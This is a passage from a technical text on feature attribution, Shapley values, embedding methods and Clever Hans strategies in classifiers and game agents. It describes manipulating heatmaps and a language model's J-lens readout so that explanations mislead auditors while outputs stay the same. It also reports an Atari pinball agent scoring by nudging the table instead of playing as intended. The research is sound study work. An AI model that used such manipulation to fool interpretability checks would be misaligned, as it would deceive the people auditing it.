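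In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what would change this model's decision. The researchers trained a linear model to predict the log odds of default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set them to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent removal. This was almost bound to happen, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the prediction by exactly the feature's independent score.

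A biologist may care more about the disease than about the model. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their linear model tended to pick out a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional removal spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. However, a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes can provide some of the same improvement, so changing the definition of absence was not the only remedy.

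The main objection to independent removal is that it evaluates the network on inputs that could not occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Filling in the third column independently of the other two nearly always breaks that relation, and the network has learned little about such inputs in training.

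Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, measured the damage in an artificial task. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so the researchers expected those five features to get the five highest scores. With independent removal, they didn't for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional removal failed far less often. Independent removal did worse because it mixed features from unrelated points, which turned ordinary points into outliers. A defender of independent removal could reply that the expected ranking comes from how the researchers made the data, and that the detector may respond to the other features.

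Conditional removal has its own problem with redundant columns, which can change the scores of other features. Suppose the rule is "tag OR horse shape" and each feature appears independently in half of the photographs. For a photograph with both, each feature gets 0.125. If we add a column that duplicates the shape, each of the three columns gets 0.083, so the tag's score falls by a third although the rule is the same. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the definitions a catch-22.

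*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that fills in the absent features independently but counts only the combinations that a separate classifier labels realistic. This keeps the model's behaviour on impossible inputs from affecting the scores. It doesn't resolve the case of two identical features, because discarding the unequal pairs leaves only $x_1=x_2$, and the features again split the credit equally.

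Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and used independent removal as an approximation. However, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that recent work and the most common software have adopted the independent version. Independent removal seems the better default for finding the features a function uses, provided that someone checks how much the scores depend on unrealistic inputs.

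### Estimating the conditional version

Conditional removal is also harder to compute. With a few yes-or-no features, you can look up the data points that match, but for a set of pixels there may be no matches. Frye and colleagues developed two methods to address this problem.

The first uses a generative model called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an input into a few coordinates, and its decoder turns them back into an input. Frye and colleagues add another encoder that receives only the present features and learns to predict a distribution over the full input's coordinates. To fill in the missing features, they draw coordinates from this distribution, decode them, and run the network on the result. The average output over many draws estimates $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$.

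The second trains a surrogate network $g$ to predict the original network's output from partial inputs by minimising $(f(x)-g(x_S))^2$. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average output over all inputs that match $x_S$, which is $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$.

The surrogate was more accurate. On handwritten digits its mean squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for the generative model and 0.045 for independent removal. The error can't reach zero, because a partial input doesn't fully determine the output. Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error for a survey of drug use. It was 0.0436, and the surrogate's error was 0.0441. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many evaluations of the original network. But each new network needs a new surrogate, while one generative model works for every network trained on the same data.

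*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this extra training for small tables by using TabPFN. This network has already been trained on more than 100 million artificial tables and can predict a column of a new table from examples. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of the paper's comparisons and only slightly worse than the best in the rest. Olsen and Christensen still evaluated every subset of features, so the tables had to have few columns.

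Frye and colleagues also used conditional removal to study a sensitive feature. They trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Then they trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when they switched the entry for sex. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. The average Shapley value for sex dropped to zero with independent removal, but the explanations of the two networks were similar with conditional removal.

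Both results are correct. Changing only the entry for sex no longer affects the prediction, but the predictions still vary with sex, presumably because other columns carry much of the same information. A score from conditional removal is a reason to investigate such a dependence, but it does not prove unfair treatment. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not include it, only because it correlated with features the model used.

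### Directions along the manifold and away from it

Removing features independently often moves an input off the data manifold, the region near which realistic inputs lie. Even a very small change can do this. Tangent directions run along the manifold, as when the head turns slightly in a photograph of a face. Normal directions are perpendicular to the manifold and lead to unrealistic inputs, such as the same face with a faint pattern of noise. If the manifold has intrinsic dimension $k$ and the input has $d$ features, there are $k$ independent tangent directions and $d-k$ normal ones.

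If the two identical features can take any value, the data lie on the line $x_1=x_2$, with tangent direction (1,1) and normal direction (1,−1). The gradient of $f=x_1$ is (1,0), which splits into a tangent part (0.5, 0.5) and a normal part (0.5, −0.5). The gradient of $f=x_2$ is (0,1), which has the same tangent part but the opposite normal part. The tangent part therefore splits the credit equally, much as conditional removal does, and only the normal part shows which feature the function uses.

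*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that attributions are more meaningful to people when more of the attribution vector $E$ lies in the manifold's tangent directions. The paper measures this by the share $\lVert PE\rVert/\lVert E\rVert$, where $P$ keeps only the tangent part. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all $d$ directions, of which $k$ are tangent, so its expected share is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. This is about 0.1 for the paper's digit images, where $k=10$ and $d=1024$. The researchers generated these images with a decoder that has ten coordinates, so they knew the manifold exactly and could calculate its tangent directions from the decoder's derivatives.

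On all six image datasets, raw gradients had a larger share of their length in tangent directions than expected by chance. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Input × Gradient (which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value) had larger shares than raw gradients on every dataset. On the digits, the average share for raw gradients was 0.31, which still leaves about 90% of the squared length in normal directions. The average was 0.40 for Input × Gradient and 0.68 for the gradients of a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs.

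Bordt and colleagues also asked people which of two heatmaps better highlighted the object in a small colour photograph. In 300 comparisons, people chose Input × Gradient 217 times and the raw gradient 36 times. The average shares were 0.43 for Input × Gradient and 0.27 for the raw gradient. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying by the pixel values puts some of the picture into the heatmap whatever the network does. When people compared randomly chosen pairs of digit heatmaps, they showed a smaller preference in the same direction, 315 to 143.

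A large share doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since a random vector in the tangent space has a share of 1 but is unrelated to the network. *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calculates Shapley values for a generative model's coordinates, then uses the model's derivatives to map them to the pixels of radar images. The resulting heatmaps lie in the generative model's tangent space by construction, so a large share would not be evidence of their quality. Bordt and colleagues treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Even treating it as necessary favours the data over the function, because when two features are identical in the data, the part of the attribution normal to the manifold shows which one the network uses.

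### Changing attributions without changing predictions

Gradients can also vary sharply between nearly identical inputs. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely noticeable changes to photographs so that their heatmaps resembled a chosen target. For example, a photograph of a dog could have the heatmap of a cat. The network's output stayed almost constant, and the predicted class never changed. This worked for six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP.

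This happens because a gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. Where this surface bends sharply, a small step along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. Neurons that compute $\max(0,z)$ give the surface sharp creases. Replacing this function with a smoother one when computing the attribution largely restored the original heatmaps. Without such smoothing, someone could make changes too small to see in a photograph and move it to another group on a strategy map.

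*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) changed the network rather than the inputs. In its simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank then adds taxes, which are always 40% of income, as another input. Since $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the gradient makes gender look negligible.

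Independent Shapley values are vulnerable to the same trick. For an applicant whose income is one unit above average, income gets a score of 400.1 and taxes get −400. An auditor can expose the manipulation by adding the two scores, which gives 0.1 again, but must know which columns to combine.

Anders and colleagues proved more generally that for any classifier, there is another with the same outputs everywhere on the data manifold and a gradient close to almost any chosen target. Agreement on realistic inputs fixes only the $k$ tangent components of the gradient and leaves the other $d-k$ free, so after rescaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most $k/d$. They also trained image networks whose heatmaps showed the number 42, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

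This can matter even when no one is dishonest. Training on realistic inputs does not directly determine the normal components, so they can depend on incidental details of training, and two networks with the same predictions could produce different maps.

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the tangent part of the gradient, which must be the same for any two networks that agree on the manifold. In the loan example, this gives about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes, both before and after the manipulation. For images, one first has to estimate the tangent directions from neighbouring images or an autoencoder. For a standard set of small colour photographs, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

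Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, extended the argument to hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They studied the J-lens, which converts a language model's hidden activations into a ranked list of words using the derivatives of the last layer with respect to an earlier one, averaged over many texts. Activations from real texts lie near a manifold of their own. The researchers proved that changing the model's behavior away from this manifold can alter the J-lens almost freely without affecting the outputs for real texts.

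They showed this on one sentence with a small addition to Meta's LLaMA-3.2 3B. In the readout, "banana" fell to rank 83 and "toaster" rose to first, while the model's most likely continuation stayed the same.

Keeping only the tangent part made the J-lens substantially worse in all three language models tested. In the middle and late layers, the tangent parts from different texts largely cancelled out when averaged, and much of the useful signal was in the normal part. The normal part can be manipulated, but in an ordinary trained model it is far from random.

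## From attribution vectors to a map: distances, embeddings and clusters

Suppose we have computed 10,000 attribution vectors for one network. Before we can group them, we have to decide what makes two of them similar. Some choices merge different strategies, and others split one strategy in two.

### Signs, scale and distance

Dropping the signs of the scores can hide evidence against a class. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in watermarked photographs, where the watermark was bolder on most of the smiling faces. In one photograph of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the mouth got a positive score for "not smiling" and the watermark a negative one. Without the signs, both would appear to support the class. Keeping the signs is therefore safer, unless the only question is where the network's evidence is, whether for or against the class.

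Data analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation so that features measured on larger scales don't dominate. Attributions already share the units of the output, and rescaling them can give too much weight to features that barely vary. If a tag's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 and 99 background pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.001, rescaling gives the background 99% of the total variance.

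Scaling each vector to the same length is a different choice, and it decides whether the strength of the evidence matters. Let the scores for tag and horse shape be $a=(0.8,\,0.2)$ in one photograph and $b=(0.08,\,0.02)$ in another. Their Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two points, is 0.74. Their cosine distance,

$$1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

is 0, because it depends only on the angle between the vectors. Now add a third photograph with scores $c=(0.5,\,0.5)$. Its Euclidean distance from $a$ is 0.42 and its cosine distance is 0.14, so the nearest neighbour of $a$ is $c$ by Euclidean distance and $b$ by cosine distance.

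Cosine distance fits the idea of a strategy better, since $a$ and $b$ rely on the tag and the shape in the same proportions. But it works badly for very short vectors. The direction of $(0.001,\,-0.002)$ may be just estimation error, and cosine distance gives it as much weight as the direction of $a$. One solution is to set aside inputs with very short vectors before clustering.

Heatmaps are also hard to compare because the same object can appear in slightly different places. Two strips of four pixels with scores $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$ have a cosine distance of 1, the maximum when no scores are negative. If we add the first two pixels together and the last two together, both strips become $(1,0)$ and the distance is 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrink all heatmaps to a common size before comparing them, which also speeds up the computation. However, shrinking blurs small cues, and positive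 and negative scores in the same block can cancel.

Shrinking doesn't help when two cues occupy the same pixels, such as a background's texture and colour. Delzer and Bender point out that attributions to a deeper layer of the network may separate such cues.

### Straight directions: principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to replace long vectors with a few coordinates. We subtract the average attribution vector $\bar\phi$ from each vector $\phi^{(i)}$ and compute the covariance matrix

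$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\phi^{(i)}-\bar\phi)(\phi^{(i)}-\bar\phi)^\top.$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its eigenvector. PCA keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

A PCA plot is easy to interpret because each axis is a weighted sum of attributions. One can see, for example, that points further right have higher scores for the tag. PCA also never increases distances, so two points are at least as far apart in attribution space as they are in the plot. However, points that overlap in the plot may be separated in a direction that PCA dropped.

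PCA easily loses rare strategies. If 10 of 10,000 inputs form a group at distance 1 from the rest, the separation adds only about 0.001 to the variance. An unimportant direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01, so PCA would keep that direction first. An auditor looking for a rare Clever Hans strategy should not rely on the first two components.

### Neighbours: spectral embedding

Spectral embedding works from the similarities between neighbours. Spectral relevance analysis uses it, and Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

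1. Connect each input to its $k$ nearest neighbours in attribution space.
2. Give each connection the Gaussian similarity $s_{ij}=\exp(-\lVert\phi^{(i)}-\phi^{(j)}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Unconnected inputs get 0.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and the sum of each row in a diagonal matrix $D$, and compute the graph Laplacian $L=I-D^{-1}S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.
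4. Find the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per input, and an input's entries in these eigenvectors are its new coordinates.
5. Cluster the inputs by their new coordinates.

The Laplacian is useful because of what its eigenvalues measure. If we write $y_i$ for the entry of input $i$ in an eigenvector and $d_i$ for the sum of row $i$ of $S$, the eigenvalue is

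$$\lambda=\frac{\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i\,y_i^2}.$$

It is small when similar inputs have nearly equal entries. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues therefore keep similar inputs together.

Consider four inputs in two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.05 across pairs. We connect all of them and set the similarity of an input to itself to 0. Each row of $S$ then adds up to 1, and the Laplacian is

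$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.9&1&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.05&-0.05&1&-0.9\\-0.05&-0.05&-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | Nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.2 | The two pairs |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1.9 | The inputs of the first pair |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.9 | The inputs of the second pair |

The eigenvalue is only 0.2 for the split between the two pairs, which breaks weak connections, and rises to 1.9 for a split within a pair, which breaks a strong one. This jump is called the eigengap, and it indicates two clusters because it comes after the second eigenvalue. If we keep the first two eigenvectors, both inputs in the first pair have the coordinates (1, 1) and both in the second have (1, −1).

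The result depends on $\sigma$. If we double $\sigma$ without moving the inputs, the similarities rise to 0.97 and 0.47, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.99, 1.51 and 1.51. The largest gap now comes after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) warns that the eigengap, which works well for pronounced clusters, becomes less reliable as clusters get noisier or overlap more. The result also depends on the number of neighbours, $k$. If $k$ is too small, a continuous band of inputs can break into disconnected pieces. Each piece adds an eigenvalue of exactly 0, as a genuine cluster with no links to the others would.

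### Assigning the groups

The last step uses a clustering algorithm, commonly k-means. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats these last two steps. K-means always returns the number of groups requested, even when the data has no distinct groups.

Density-based methods can leave some inputs unclustered. DBSCAN finds inputs with enough neighbours within a fixed radius, joins those that lie within that radius of each other, and labels isolated inputs as noise. A single radius works poorly when some clusters are much denser than others. HDBSCAN in effect tries all radii and keeps the groups that persist as the radius changes, which takes more computation, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) notes.

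A dataset with a thousand classes has a thousand sets of eigenvalues, and someone still has to decide which to look at. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) automates this by scoring how far apart each class's clusters are compared with the spread inside them. High-scoring classes are the first candidates for inspection. The score is useful for ranking classes but doesn't test whether clusters exist, since k-means will divide any cloud of points into somewhat separated parts.

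Anders and colleagues also compute both the clusters and the two-dimensional plot from the spectral embedding, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues compute the plot from the similarities. Using the embedding for both makes the map easier to read because the cluster colours match the groups of points more closely. This match is not evidence for the clusters, since the clusters and the plot come from the same coordinates.

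### Random walks: diffusion maps

A diffusion map treats similarities as the probabilities of a random walk between inputs. Two inputs are close if walkers that start from them are likely to be in the same places after $t$ steps. This distance accounts for every route between the inputs, so one accidental link between two groups has little effect.

In the four-input example, let each input have a similarity of 1 to itself, so that a walker can stay where it is. Each row of $S$ now adds up to 2, and a walker stays within its pair with probability $(1+0.9)/2=0.95$ at each step. The matrix of step probabilities, $D^{-1}S$, has the same eigenvectors as before, with eigenvalues of 1, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The diffusion map multiplies the entries of each eigenvector by its eigenvalue to the power $t$. After two steps, this factor is 0.81 for the difference between the pairs and 0.0025 for the differences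 within them, so each pair has almost shrunk to a point. After 50 steps, the factor for the difference between the pairs has fallen to 0.005, and the two pairs have nearly merged.

The number of steps and $\sigma$ thus set the scale of the map. Diffusion maps are especially suitable when strategies blend gradually into one another, because a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods appears as a curve.

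### Islands: t-SNE and UMAP

Most published maps of attributions use t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep each point's neighbours close in two dimensions. In t-SNE, the probability that input $i$ would pick input $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert\phi^{(i)}-\phi^{(j)}\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert\phi^{(i)}-\phi^{(k)}\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The main setting is the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours per input, and 30 is a common value. The algorithm adjusts $\sigma_i$ for each input to match the chosen perplexity. For each pair of inputs, it averages the probabilities for the two directions to get $p_{ij}$. It also defines a similarity $q_{ij}$ between their positions $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the plot, proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$. It then moves the points to reduce $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This sum rises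 sharply when neighbours end up far apart, but only a little when inputs that are not neighbours end up close together.

UMAP also builds a weighted graph of neighbours. It pulls connected points together and pushes randomly chosen others apart. Its main settings are the number of neighbours, usually 15, and a minimum distance that controls how tightly points can pack. Using more neighbours puts more emphasis on the overall arrangement.

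t-SNE and UMAP are closely related. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites a demonstration that varying the strength of attraction in t-SNE produces a range of plots, including those of UMAP and of Laplacian eigenmaps, a form of spectral embedding. Agreement between a t-SNE plot and a UMAP plot is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between plots from two unrelated methods.

Distances between islands mean little in either plot. Once two groups are well separated, moving them further apart hardly changes the quantity the algorithm minimises, so their final positions can depend on where they started. An island's size is also a poor guide to how varied its members are, because t-SNE adjusts $\sigma_i$ to give inputs in dense and sparse regions the same number of neighbours.

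The islands can mislead too. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. This can happen because adding the same constant to every squared distance changes the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, so $p_{j|i}$ stays the same.

Suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them, so that members of different groups are twice as far apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of only 1.5%, but the t-SNE plot stays the same. Bergam and colleagues did this with measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells. The altered data had much weaker clusters, but its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original.

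This could be a strength, because independent noise in many features adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can find groups that noise has almost hidden. An isolated cluster in the plot may therefore be real, but the sharpness of its separation doesn't measure how different its members are from other inputs. When all distances in the data are nearly equal, tiny changes can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues showed this with 200 equally spaced points by changing the squared distances by about 1%.

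t-SNE also handles outliers poorly. Bergam and colleagues proved that it cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. Adding a single point can even destroy the clusters in the plot. When they placed one at the average of two high-dimensional clusters, the plot became a shapeless blob. In high dimensions, the average of a cloud can be closer to every point than the points are to each other, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of every point.

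UMAP has similar problems. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran it up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets with default settings. For some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. For a single round cloud of random points, the plots hardly changed, but their dense and sparse patches came from chance variation in the sample, so a pattern that persists across runs can still be noise.

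### A receiver with one band and no clear groups

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) show how much an embedding can affect the clusters. They studied DeepRx, a network that recovers transmitted bits from noisy radio signals, and clustered its layer activations rather than attributions. Their results therefore concern the clustering procedure more than the network's strategies.

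HDBSCAN on the raw activations left every signal unclustered. After the researchers reduced the activations to 15 dimensions with UMAP, HDBSCAN sometimes placed every signal in a cluster. The results varied erratically with the layer and settings, and the researchers stopped using UMAP for clustering.

They then summarised each channel's activations by their distribution and clustered the summaries. With settings chosen to leave few signals out, nearly all the signals fell into one large cluster, and the cluster quality measures were close to zero. A two-dimensional UMAP plot showed a continuous band instead, ordered by signal-to-noise ratio.

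The band also comes from UMAP, so its exact shape may not be reliable. But UMAP was not given the signal-to-noise ratio, so the ordering is probably not an artefact. The ordering also makes sense because conventional receivers adjust gradually to noise rather than switching between a few modes. Dividing such a band into clusters would suggest several strategies where there is only a gradual change.

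### Checking a map

The easiest check is to repeat the plot with different random seeds and different values of the main settings. Nylund and colleagues align the plots by rotating and rescaling them, then place each point at its median position and colour it by how much it moves between runs. Because patterns that persist across runs can still be noise, they also change the data slightly before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced spurious patterns without much effect on the average quality of the plots. Larger changes improved several measures of the overall arrangement but damaged local detail.

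Groups that appear in the plot should also appear when the attribution vectors are clustered directly, or after a PCA that keeps several dozen components. The adjusted Rand index measures how well these clusters match the islands in the plot. It counts the pairs of inputs that both groupings put together or both keep apart, and corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Clustering in many dimensions is difficult, as the raw activations of DeepRx show, so failing to find groups there doesn't prove that none exist.

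Resampling tests whether a group depends on a few particular inputs. We repeatedly draw, say, 80% of the inputs, cluster each sample, and record how often each pair lands in the same group. If the inputs are frames from games or scans from patients, we should keep all the frames from a game or all the scans from a patient together when we draw. Otherwise near-copies will make a group look more stable than it is.

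It also helps to run the whole procedure on artificial vectors drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the attributions. These vectors have no real clusters, so any separate groups in their plot are artifacts of the procedure.

New inputs provide another, limited test of a clustering. Tuononen and colleagues tested their clusterings on signals whose echoes were spread over a longer time than any in training. The original procedure placed 15.6% of these signals in a cluster, while the revised one placed only two signals. The revised procedure also placed fewer familiar signals in a cluster, 79.0% compared with 91.8%. A clustering can do well on this test by separating familiar data from unfamiliar data, even if its divisions within the familiar data are arbitrary.

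### Which features shape the map

Once a group has passed these checks, the simplest way to describe it is to compare its average attribution vector with the averages of the other groups. This comparison doesn't explain why the plot has a particular shape or identify which features separate two regions of a continuous band. Several methods address these questions by attributing the embedding itself to its input features, which on a strategy map are the original attributions.

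*Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2021) introduced ClusterShapley, which explains groups in a dimensionality reduction plot. A user outlines the groups by hand or takes them from labels or a clustering algorithm. The method measures an input's distance from the centre of each group in the original feature space, then divides each distance by their total. An input at distances 1 and 3 from two centres gets 0.25 and 0.75. KernelSHAP divides each of these numbers among the features. A smaller number means a closer group, so a feature with a negative score draws the input towards that group.

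ClusterShapley uses the plot only to define the groups. It explains distances from centres in the original space, and these distances may have little to do with how t-SNE or UMAP arranged the points. For example, the centre of a crescent-shaped group can lie outside the group.

FADEx, the method of Meneses and colleagues, stays closer to the plot. For each input, it takes the nearest neighbours in the original space and fits a matrix $J$ that predicts their displacement in the plot from their displacement in the features, $\Delta y\approx J\,\Delta x$. It then finds the two perpendicular feature directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, that $J$ turns into movement in the plot, and the factors $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2$ by which $J$ stretches them. The score of feature $j$ is

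$$|v_{1j}x_j|+\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}|v_{2j}x_j|.$$

The factor $\lambda_1$ also measures distortion, because the plot stretches the neighbourhood when $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and shrinks it when $\lambda_1$ is below 1.

Meneses and colleagues tested FADEx on 2,000 artificial points with twelve features. The points formed three groups, and each group differed from the others in its own set of four features. Clustering the FADEx scores recovered the groups, and the average scores identified the features that distinguished them. In a more realistic test, they plotted a network's hidden features for photographs of cats and dogs. Two small clusters contained both animals, and the researchers used FADEx to trace these clusters to wire fences and grids in the pictures.

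The formula has a drawback for strategy maps. It multiplies by $x_j$, so a feature with zero attribution always scores zero. If a group stands out because the network did not use the tag, FADEx will still give the tag a score of zero.

*MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to reproduce the plot's coordinates from the features. Integrated Gradients or another attribution method can then score each feature's contribution to each coordinate. The second network can also place new inputs on the map. In a t-SNE plot of immune cells from tumours, the ten highest-scoring genes for the B-cell region included two well-known B-cell markers. On handwritten digits, the scores agreed more closely with attributions from digit classifiers than earlier methods' scores did. A method can do well in this comparison by highlighting pixels that distinguish digits, even if those pixels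 did not shape the plot.

Jung and colleagues caution that their method explains the second network, which copies the plot, and not the algorithm that made the plot. The network can reproduce every position while relying on different features from the algorithm, particularly if some features are nearly duplicates.

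## Strategies found in image classifiers and game players

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) became known in 2019 for its findings about two image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained both on PASCAL VOC, a long-used benchmark of photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Both models are long out of date, but the study is still a good example of the whole procedure, including the final tests.

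The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well. On a scale from 0 to 100, the network's average precision was 81.6 and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.5. One could not tell from these scores that they worked differently.

For each class, the researchers computed an LRP heatmap for every test image, summed the scores within each cell of a 20 by 20 grid and applied the spectral embedding. For the network's horse heatmaps, the largest eigengap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single connected cloud. For the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

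### Four groups of horses

The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, one for portrait-format pictures and one for landscape, it was on a source tag, a line of copyright text near the bottom left corner of pictures from one horse-themed website. About a fifth of the horse images had the tag, and apparently nobody had noticed it.

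The four strategies are groups of heatmaps, and a person might reasonably count three, because the two tag groups are arguably one strategy. The tag covers a different part of a tall picture than of a wide one, so it probably ended up in different grid cells once all the heatmaps had the same shape.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the tag by editing pictures. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in that corner disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's label changed to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network. These are only a few examples, but the same pattern held across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than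 in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

Comparing success rates in this way can mislead when features occur together. Both classifiers did better on pictures with hurdles, but these pictures also tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, so the improvement may not mean that both used the hurdles. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, and only the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the hurdles. Editing the hurdles out would test more directly whether each classifier relies on them.

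The Fisher vector classifier similarly relied on water in the lower part of the picture to recognize boats. A boat that hid some of the water could even count against the class "boat". The classifier labeled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network avoided these shortcuts. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate summaries for fixed regions of the picture, which makes it easy to learn that something in one corner matters. The network had also been trained on many ImageNet pictures of animals and vehicles, so it already had features for recognising the objects themselves.

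### A strategy that people had missed

The network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had scaled down each photograph and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces smooth blue bands above and below the picture. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps with strong relevance on these bands. The researchers had missed this pattern when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

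To test the finding, they filled the strips in other ways and measured the average change in the score for "aeroplane". On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the score. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping the picture or using a random plain colour. On pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score. The effect was larger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, perhaps because a camera pointed at the sky leaves roofs and trees out of the frame.

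Most of the relevance for this class was still on the aeroplanes, so the strips were a secondary cue. An average heatmap would probably have hidden them.

### Pinball without flippers

The same paper applied LRP and SpRAy to networks that play Atari video games. Deep Q-learning trains these networks to predict the long-term reward of each action from the last four frames of the game. The network then usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

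In Video Pinball, the heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, the paddles that a human player uses to keep the ball in play. The agent moved the ball only by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. It first steered the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earns an extra ball. During this phase, the heatmaps also showed relevance on the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to a pipe at the top left, and the agent bounced the ball through that pipe for as long as it could.

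This is a legitimate way to score in the video game, though a real pinball machine would soon register a tilt. Whether it is a Clever Hans strategy depends on whether the agent is supposed to score points or play pinball as people do.

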